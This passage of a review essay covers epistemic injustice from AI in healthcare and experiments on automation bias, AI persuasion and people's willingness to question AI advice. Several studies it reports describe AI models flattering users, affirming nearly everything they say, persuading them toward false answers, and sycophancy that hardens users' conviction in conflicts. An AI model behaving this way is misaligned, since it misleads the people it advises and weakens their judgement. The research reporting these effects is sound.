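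Pozzi argues that communication suffers, and quotes interviews with doctors who use prescription monitoring programmes as evidence. One doctor described "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the record secret from patients. Another checked the record outside the room and then confronted patients who seemed to be lying. In either case, a patient has little chance to explain herself. But the interviews were about monitoring programmes in general, so they do not show how much a risk score adds to the problem.

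Pozzi's main case is also a doubtful example of hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense. The patient worked out why her score was high but still could not get her record cleared. She seems to have understood her situation quite well but lacked anyone with the power to act on what she said. However, Pozzi does identify that a word people already have can change its meaning without their having any say, a possibility that Fricker's examples leave out.

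*Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* (Hardalupas, 2024) examines why such meanings are hard to change back. It builds on the philosopher Kristie Dotson's concept of contributory injustice, in which marginalised people have good concepts for their own experience, but others ignore these and keep using prejudiced ones. In an example from outside AI, long COVID patients found that doctors had no category for their persistent symptoms, so they catalogued the symptoms themselves and wrote the report that defined the condition.

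Hardalupas argues that AI makes corrections of this kind less likely through "epistemic calcification", the hardening of one way of understanding a problem. Some causes are technical. Developers have to choose categories before they can label training data, and a tool that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs leaves out how the skin feels to the patient. Other causes are social. Companies want one definition they can sell everywhere, users trust automated results too readily, and hospitals are slow to replace old software.

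One of Hardalupas's examples is a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It treated predicted cost as a measure of need. Hospitals spent less on Black patients, so the program rated them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Researchers then had the program predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Hardalupas stresses that some bias remained and that patients still could not describe their needs in their own terms. But this result also counts against the idea that software always makes categories harder to change. Once outsiders could measure the error, changing what the program predicted may well have been easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors.

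### Generative AI and its users

Systems that score or classify people assign them to categories, whereas generative AI also produces accounts and explanations. Kay and colleagues distinguish four forms of epistemic injustice that generative AI can cause.

| Form | How it arises | Example from Kay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudices from its training data to a large audience | GPT-3.5 went along with 80 of 100 prompts for known falsehoods, including that families bereaved by a school shooting were hired actors |
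| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to fabricate material that discredits others | Users of the forum 4chan circulated a guide to making racist images with Microsoft's image generator |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model lacks the background to interpret people's experience | An image generator gave Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors wide American smiles |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | A model gives some groups worse access to information | Asked about an airstrike on Kurdish fighters, GPT-3.5 on average reported fewer deaths in Turkish than in Kurdish |

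These examples come from models from 2023 or earlier, and Kay and colleagues describe their test with 100 prompts as a simulation. The examples illustrate how each form could arise, but not how often current models produce it.

Hermeneutical ignorance is the form most relevant to the woman who asked a chatbot about her quarrel. She has no common word for the possibility that both partners remember quarrels in their own favour, and a chatbot that learned from existing text can easily leave her without one.

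De Proost and Pozzi (2023) apply the idea of hermeneutical ignorance to conversation. According to Kay and colleagues, they review the literature on how a conversational system might dominate a dialogue, and focus on the immediate effects on the individual user. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviews 101 articles on chatbots as therapists and reports a related worry that systems that adapt to one person's data may locate a problem in the person and neglect their circumstances. For instance, someone worn out by two jobs might learn to describe their exhaustion as a set of symptoms. Unlike a patient with a hidden score, a chatbot's user can at least answer back. Only 11 of the 101 articles used empirical methods such as surveys, so the literature provides little evidence of how often users do.

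Bye and Kuhlmann discuss people who lose credibility because they value a machine, rather than because they disagree with one, as in most of these arguments. OpenAI's retirement of its model GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, and many protested that they had lost something important to them. Bye and Kuhlmann complain that critics treated these protests as signs of dependence or delusion and did not engage with what the users said about their loss. They write that users who question the standard warnings against seeing AI as humanlike are treated as evidence, rather than as participants in a debate, as researchers who question them are.

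Bye and Kuhlmann describe a loop that could sustain this loss of credibility. Institutions classify long, personal conversations with AI as abnormal, so users stop talking about them. Their silence seems to confirm that few people benefit from such conversations, and companies design products to discourage such use. Bye and Kuhlmann do not deny that some users come to harm. They compare the problem to dependence on prescription drugs, where doctors screen individual patients rather than presume that everyone who takes the drug is compromised.

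The comparison is a good one, but it creates a problem for their argument. Screening means checking what users say about themselves, and people who depend on something may be poor judges of whether they do. If users do hide their habits, harms will go unreported as well as benefits.

### Hummel's challenge

Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that many authors in this literature assume what they should show. He accepts that prejudice exists in medicine and that AI could make it worse, but says that if testimonial injustice requires prejudice, anyone who alleges such injustice must show that prejudice caused the disbelief. Nielsen and colleagues make the same criticism of the wider literature on healthcare, where they found no study that measured how common epistemic injustice is.

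Nielsen and colleagues use a case that Carel and Kidd published in 2014 to show how hard individual cases are to interpret. A doctor was stitching a woman's injuries after childbirth when she cried out that it really hurt and asked about anaesthetic. He replied that there was no need because he was nearly finished. Carel and Kidd concluded that her pain was "not fully registered" or did not seem worth a response. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that he may have had one stitch left, while an injection would have meant at least two more pinpricks. If so, he explained himself badly but did not disbelieve her, though nobody seems to have asked the doctor or the woman.

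Hummel next argues that automation bias is not prejudice. Researchers have documented that clinicians rely too much on software, but a doctor who overrates a score may do so with every patient, whoever they are. This can be a serious mistake without being an epistemic injustice. His argument is a problem for his opponents because *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (BMJ, 2023), an essay against judging patients by risk scores, lists automation bias first among its reasons.

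*Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who comes to an emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts. A model rates the patient's need as low because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer the patient back to outpatient care. The article calls this a form of testimonial injustice because the model's rating counted for more than the patient's plea. Hummel's argument implies that this is not enough, and that one would also have to know whether prejudice against people with this diagnosis shaped the model or the staff's response. That is quite possible, but the case as described does not settle it.

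Hummel also argues that some discounting is warranted. A credibility deficit means that a speaker is believed less than they deserve, and the level of belief they deserve may be low. He borrows the philosopher Morten Byskov's example of airline passengers, whose great interest in a safe flight does not entitle them to a say in how to fly the plane. If a validated system predicted addiction far better than patients or doctors could, ignoring the predictions of patients and doctors might not be an injustice. Insisting on human judgement would then give people an unearned epistemic privilege. Hummel adds that an accurate system could help patients, for instance by supporting a report that a prejudiced doctor would dismiss.

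This argument has to be made separately for each question, because an AI system that is an authority on whether a patient will misuse medication is not therefore an authority on why she had four prescribers. Hummel himself expects AI to have authority only over narrow tasks.

Hummel's last argument is that even when an injustice has occurred, that doesn't settle what to do. Medical ethics involves weighing several principles, including respect for autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice, and none of them always takes priority. A doctor may respect a competent patient's refusal of chemotherapy even though the treatment might help, and in other cases may treat a patient against their will. Hummel sees no reason to treat epistemic justice differently. Two popular standards for AI, meaningful human control and value alignment, don't give it automatic priority either.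 A tool could therefore be worth using even if it led doctors to wrong some patients as knowers, if it improved care enough.

Others reply that listening is part of good care. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab holds that good care includes epistemic justice, and Bortolotti holds that epistemic injustice gets in the way of successful clinical encounters. Hummel answers that both sides want good care but disagree about how much epistemic injustice damages it and how to weigh that damage. How much it damages care is partly an empirical question. Kidd and Carel note that patients who feel unheard may give incomplete reports of their symptoms, which can lead to extra tests and put their treatment at risk. A trial that counted only a tool's correct predictions would miss these effects.

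### Injustice without a prejudiced person

Structural accounts avoid Hummel's first two arguments because they do not require any individual to be prejudiced. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Pozzi cites, argues that institutions can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to. A hospital that displays a risk flag but has no field for the patient's explanation would be an example, even if every doctor were fair-minded. Dotson's contributory injustice likewise depends on whose concepts an institution uses or ignores. Hardalupas gives the example of officials who reject an asylum seeker's claim because the danger she faces does not fit their categories, although she can point to other sources that recognise it.

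Fricker's theory already treats hermeneutical injustice as structural. Hummel focuses on testimonial injustice for simplicity, so his point about automation bias does not address Pozzi's claim that software changes what "addiction" means.

Hummel answers Anderson and Dotson in a single sentence, saying that analogous remarks apply to accounts based on features other than prejudice. In other words, anyone who alleges a structural injustice has to show that the structure exists and has the alleged effect. That is fair, but it is much easier than proving prejudice, which requires evidence about a doctor's mind. An investigator can find out whether a hospital lets patients correct a flag by reading its procedures and trying to correct one.

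Hummel concludes that NarxCare, the American software that produces opioid risk scores, causes epistemic injustice. He argues that its scores are poorly validated and inflated for marginalised patients, that doctors in effect have to use it, and that patients and doctors therefore lose credibility on matters they know about. He does not show that any doctor who uses it is prejudiced, so his verdict seems to rely on a structural account. Either his requirement of prejudice is too strict, or his verdict on NarxCare needs more support.

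The structural accounts also have a weakness, because every institution excludes some testimony. An airline has no procedure for collecting passengers' views on the angle of descent, and nobody calls that unjust. Anderson's idea therefore needs something like Hummel's test of relevance, so that an exclusion counts as unjust only if the people excluded know something relevant to the decision. With that addition, it fits risk software better than the idea of a prejudiced hearer does, because it explains how a patient can lose credibility at several hospitals in a row without meeting anyone who is prejudiced against her.

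### Evidence for an injustice in a given case

Hummel proposes assessing two stages separately. In the first, people decide what the problem is, for example whether the goal is to relieve pain or to reduce prescriptions. Hummel would assess this stage by whether those affected can still contest and revise that choice once the software is in use. In the second, the problem is settled, and Hummel would assess whether the tool is more accurate than the judgement it replaces and whether patients do better.

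*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) measures lost credibility as a testimonial deficit, the gap between a speaker's reliability and the credibility that a hearer assigns to them, |*r* − *c*|. In the example of the overrated software, the deficit is 33 percentage points for flagged patients in general (69 − 36) and 44 for those with several chronic illnesses (80 − 36). Because the formula takes the absolute value, believing somebody too much by the same amount would give the same result, so an auditor also has to record the direction. The formula doesn't show why the gap exists either. Quaresmini and colleagues call the gap an injustice only when it is systematic and structured by prejudice about identity.

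An experiment could separate the causes by giving doctors the same patient history in four versions, with or without a software flag and with one of two social identities. If the flag lowered doctors' belief in both patients equally, they would be showing automation bias or responding reasonably to evidence, depending on the software's accuracy. If they believed one patient less even without a flag, that would suggest prejudice. If they believed both patients equally without a flag, but the flag lowered their belief in one far more than in the other, the software would be bringing out a prejudice.

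An investigator cannot run such an experiment on a single patient, but can still check whether what the patient said was true, perhaps with a letter from her clinic, and whether it was relevant to the decision. The doctor's notes may show how much the flag affected that decision. The doctor's response to the letter is especially informative, because Fricker defines prejudice partly by its resistance to counterevidence. A doctor who merely trusted the software too much should be easier to persuade.

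Nielsen and colleagues recommend studying both the patient's and the doctor's side, since a patient can feel unheard by a doctor who listened, and a prejudiced doctor is usually unaware of the prejudice. They therefore suggest borrowing methods from research on implicit bias. So in a single case, it will often be possible to show that the patient deserved more belief than she got, and that the hospital gave her no way to correct the record, but not that anyone was prejudiced.

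These methods all require an independent measure of whether the patient was right, and for some conditions there is none. Hummel's example is fibromyalgia, in which pain persists although the standard tests find nothing. He concedes that demanding evidence can itself be unjust if it excludes what such patients know. An auditor who judged these patients' reliability by their test results would find no credibility deficit, no matter how little their doctors believed them.

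## Experiments on whether people question what an AI tells them

Psychologists who study how people respond to AI usually ask participants questions with known answers, so they can deliberately give wrong advice and count how many participants reject it. The method comes from research on automation in aviation.

### Automation bias in cockpits and simulators

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what pilots did when their computerised aids were wrong. They described two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation although other instruments contradict it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In one simulator study, a false warning reported an engine fire that no other instrument showed, and many of the pilots shut the engine down. In a later laboratory study by Skitka,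 Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored simulated gauges, and those with a good but imperfect aid missed events that those without one caught.

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found a related effect, which they called complacency. People doing several tasks at once noticed fewer failures in an automatic system when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both effects occur in experts as well as in novices. Researchers have proposed three main causes: following a cue saves effort, people think the computer analyses better than they do, and they check less when they feel it shares the responsibility. The third is consistent with a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people made fewer errors of commission when experimenters held them accountable for accuracy.

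The pilots had instruments that could show the aid was wrong, but a person who asks a chatbot a question often has only a hunch to check the answer against.

### Adopting wrong answers to puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

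In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. Average confidence was 77 per cent with the chatbot and 65 per cent without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who got more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

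Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer about 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answer unaided. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of that influence. Accuracy fell by 14 points across all puzzles, which implies a fall of about 27 points on the puzzles where people opened the chat (14.3/0.528), assuming the chatbot made no difference when they left it closed.

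In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate overall but did not reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a reasoning test or said they enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants and used six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and their language model got almost all the questions wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank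 or say that they didn't know.

In the first experiment, people without AI withheld 36 per cent of their answers, and people who could consult it withheld 6 per cent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. People without AI then withheld 44 per cent, and those who could consult it withheld 3 per cent. In a later experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, and withholding fell from 35 to 1 per cent.

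In these first two experiments, participants lost nothing for a wrong answer, so they had little reason to withhold a guess that the AI had supplied. In the other three, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows results from the first experiment to remind participants of these terms before every question, which had 843 participants. It omits wrong answers, which make up the remainder.

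| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing. On these averages, a participant without AI lost 3 cents and a participant with AI lost 36.

Marcoccia and colleagues found that payments made people withhold only modestly more answers, and by about as much with AI as without it. They had predicted that payments would increase withholding, but that access to AI would weaken the effect. Payments also made participants more careful about the AI. Those who were paid consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payments, and gave more right answers.

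The payments rewarded people for admitting doubt, but they did little, partly because the AI had already removed most of that doubt. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without payments was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. With payments, the averages were 38 and 74. Under this payment rule, it makes sense to answer whenever you think you are more likely to be right than wrong, as someone who feels 74 per cent sure does.

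Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants did not know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe it about a uniform, and nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually correct. Still, people who had the AI gave fewer right answers in total, so some of them must have replaced an answer they could have got right, not just an "I don't know".

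People who doubt a label often have no rival explanation ready, so they need to be able to object by saying "I don't know." The woman whose partner denied making a promise could reasonably say she doesn't know why he denied it. She would then have a reason to look for old messages or ask her sister what he said. If she accepts the word "gaslighting" at once, she no longer has a question to investigate. In the experiments, people always had the option to decline but stopped using it. Telling users that they are free to disagree may therefore achieve little.

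### Feedback on whether the AI was right

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice they received, while the comparison group rejected 20 per cent. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment does not show which made the difference.

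Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied whether people saw the correct answer after each conversation with an AI assistant. Participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with the assistant for up to five minutes each. The assistant argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Among people who received feedback, an assistant with a record of being right persuaded 67 per cent, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded 38 per cent and the inaccurate one 48 per cent, so people had not learned to distrust the inaccurate assistant.

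The questions were hard enough that people in a pilot test got 47 per cent of them right, about the same as tossing a coin, so most had little chance of spotting an error unaided. When participants were already very confident in their own answer, the assistant did better arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Otherwise, arguing for the truth gave it no clear advantage. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

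People affected by a contested label rarely get such feedback. A doctor who refuses a flagged patient a strong painkiller doesn't find out whether the patient would have misused it. The woman who leaves her partner may never learn whether he had honestly forgotten his promise. In both cases, the decision prevents the evidence that could have shown the label was wrong from appearing.

### Conversational style, voice and verification tools

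Unlike cockpit alarms, chatbots can also be conversational. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant, which then gave them false information in a more or less conversational style. One of the claims, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

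The experiment also compared four versions of a verification tool: none, a small warning icon, a button that users could click to check the answer, and a button that they had to click to continue. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. People who already doubted a claim were probably more likely to click, so comparing them with those who didn't may overstate the optional button's effect. Such a tool also needs a source that can settle the question. It could check whether ginger beats chemotherapy against medical evidence, but it could not check what the woman's partner promised, because no database records that.

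A human-like voice does not always make advice more influential. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 people read short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses and then listened to an AI recommendation. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy than the machine-like one, but the voice made no detectable difference to their decisions. The advice was the same in both voices. Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the information, which may be easier to change than what people do with it.

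### People who keep their view

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues scripted the AI's recommendations to contradict each participant's own diagnosis in half of the cases. Participants changed their diagnosis in 46 per cent of those cases, and in only 1 per cent of the cases where the AI agreed with them. When contradicted, they therefore kept their first diagnosis more often than not, even though most had little basis for it.

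Participants' confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed with them, but fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. The evidence for that is weak, because after a contradiction nearly half of the participants were rating their confidence in a different diagnosis, the one the AI had recommended. Those who kept their own diagnosis lost 0.36 points, but they may have had the best reasons for it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a belief switch, which is a change of position, from a belief shift, which is a change in how strongly someone holds a position. People can shift without switching, keeping their answer but losing some of the confidence they would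 need to defend it.

Expectations also affect whether people accept a contradiction from an AI. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IESEG, describes three experiments in which people tended to dismiss contradictory AI suggestions when events had gone as they expected, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. They were less dismissive after a surprise. This is worrying for personal advice, because people often turn to a chatbot just after a surprise, such as a partner's denial or an unexplained symptom.

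Sometimes people doubt a third party instead of the AI. According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, people who consulted a chatbot posing as a human doctor judged the "doctor" partly by whether an AI second opinion agreed.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to a chatbot, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. These results might suggest that people can like an AI's advice without following it.

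However, the chatbot rarely disagreed with these participants. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87 per cent of conversations and never openly challenged it, whereas human advisers affirmed it in 47 per cent and challenged it in 3 per cent. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as human advisers did. The donations therefore show little about whether people question an AI that disagrees with them.

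### Persuasion on political and other contested beliefs

Persuasion experiments do test open disagreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to the AI raised agreement by about 13 points, and talking to elite debaters, who included four world champions, raised it by about 8. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

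The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters' replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, supports this explanation. An AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was told to persuade. An AI told to persuade without evidence had much less effect. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its influence.

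People who change their minds in these experiments have not necessarily failed to question what the AI told them. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after hearing good evidence has responded to reasons. But users can rarely check 294 words of claims as fast as they arrive in a conversation, and Jones and colleagues found that people often accept arguments for false answers too.

### Prior opinion, stakes and type of question

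Whether people already had an opinion explains part of the difference between these results. Hardly anyone has a view about the colour of a uniform in a film, and nearly everyone who could consult an AI about it gave an answer. People who had already chosen a diagnosis gave it up in under half of the cases where the AI contradicted them. But having an opinion offers limited protection against a long argument, as the converts in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the proposal (8.7 points, against 3.7 among those initially more favourable), perhaps because their opinions could shift further. Knowledge of the issue reduced the advantage only from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

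Stakes explain less. Small payments made people somewhat more careful in the film quiz, but the donation experiments also involved real money and gave opposite results. Donations did not change in Maier and colleagues' study, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found an AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The obvious difference is the AI's role. The second AI was a fundraiser, while the first was instructed to give advice and stay on topic, and it went along with what users already wanted. None of these experiments put anything as important as a marriage or a prescription at risk, and fear could make people either more careful or more willing to accept an answer. In the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people corrected fewer AI mistakes when doing so took extra effort, so higher stakes may not help someone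 who finds checking difficult.

The type of question probably matters most, but these experiments provide the least evidence about it. Most of the tasks have a checkable answer, so a participant who rejects a wrong answer about a film is disputing a fact. The woman with the chatbot may agree with it about every fact and still need to ask whether "gaslighting" is the right description. The policy experiments are closer to her situation because there is no answer key for whether a policy is good, but their participants were not judging a description of themselves.

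Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied everyday dilemmas in which people's values matter, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. They measured the values of 121 people and showed each of them three AI advisers. The first reasoned from the person's values to the decision those values favoured, the second reached that decision for other reasons, and the third reasoned from the person's values to the opposite decision. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the third most often, in 40 per cent of cases. So people may welcome disagreement that starts from their values, and do not simply want an AI that endorses their decision. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, and choosing an adviser is not the same as accepting or questioning its advice.

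*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the woman's situation. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A single interaction with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict, but they still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. They had little reason to question an interpretation that favoured them, so the results do not show how they would have responded to an unwelcome one.

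A direct test would ask people to describe a real quarrel with their partner, then randomly assign them a chatbot that called it either abuse or a difference in memory. Researchers could then record who questioned the description, who looked for evidence, and who still believed it a month later. This experiment would be hard to justify because it would mean telling some people, without good grounds, that their partner was abusing them, and telling some who were being abused that they and their partner merely remembered things differently.

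## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

A patient who thinks software has mislabelled her usually has to tell a doctor, who has often already seen the label. A defendant's lawyer likewise addresses a judge who already has the software's score. The label or score may have changed the professional's judgement before they hear the objection. Hospitals and courts tend to present these professionals as the safeguard against AI errors. AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

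### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual references. The researchers gave half of the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

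Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the errors.

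These averages understate the effect of the errors because only half of the cases contained one. If scores on the three cases without errors stayed the same, scores on the three with errors fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the fall was probably larger among doctors who read a faulty recommendation.

These doctors knew that language models make mistakes, and nobody required them to use one. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them. With only 22 doctors in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The error rate was also artificial. A doctor who catches one blunder in six cases has reason to suspect the other answers, and real users seldom get such a strong hint. But a mistake on a fictitious case hurts nobody, so the participants may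 have checked less than they would at work.

The written format matters most for contestability. A doctor reading a case summary cannot ask when the pain began, and there is no patient to say the diagnosis doesn't fit. The trial therefore measures how often doctors catch an error by themselves, not whether a patient's objection would have helped them catch more.

### Pathologists and radiologists

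In the Qazi trial, doctors either recognised that a recommendation was wrong or did not. Advice can also shift a judgement part of the way, an effect known as anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA can miss a mutation. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for one common test.

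Each participant judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, participants crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues therefore put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38/560). The chance that wrong advice overturns a right answer must be higher, because the 560 include all the judgements where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. However, some of the 38 may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since people who estimate the same image twice sometimes disagree with themselves and no group repeated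 the task without AI.

The AI still made estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But most of the estimates that crossed the threshold to agree with the AI ended up on the wrong side. For a patient whose sample is near 25 per cent, which side of the threshold the estimate falls on matters more than the average error.

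Time pressure did not change the number of overturned answers, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But the mistakes were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by modelling each final estimate as a weighted average of the participant's unaided estimate and the AI's prediction, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44. A pathologist who first said 20 per cent and then saw a prediction of 40 would end up near 29 (0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40), which is over the threshold. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. The AI's influence weakened but did not disappear when its predictions were poor.

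Giving weight to a second opinion is often sensible, and these weights would be reasonable if the adviser were about as good as oneself. But anchoring leaves a patient little to object to, because a pathologist who settles on 29 has not adopted the AI's estimate of 40 and can sincerely say that she used her own judgement.

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among radiologists in an earlier experiment, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

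These figures cover only the cases with wrong advice, which is partly why they look far worse than 7 per cent. A fall of 37 points on 12 of the 40 mammograms amounts to about 11 per cent of all 40 readings, and a fall of 60 points to 18 per cent. The results of the two experiments are therefore closer than they seem. The rest of the gap may reflect the ten correct suggestions at the start, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the tool.

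Errors can also fall mainly on one group of patients. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy was 73 per cent without AI, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that a model could be biased by patients' demographic characteristics, so a patient who suspected such a bias would first have to convince them that it was possible.

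### Judges shown risk scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports the first randomised field trial of algorithmic risk scores in criminal justice. A judge in Wisconsin received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool, for a random selection of bail hearings. The tool rates the risks that the defendant will miss court and that he will commit a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and separately flags the risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these three results with local considerations, such as how much misbehaviour the jurisdiction will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

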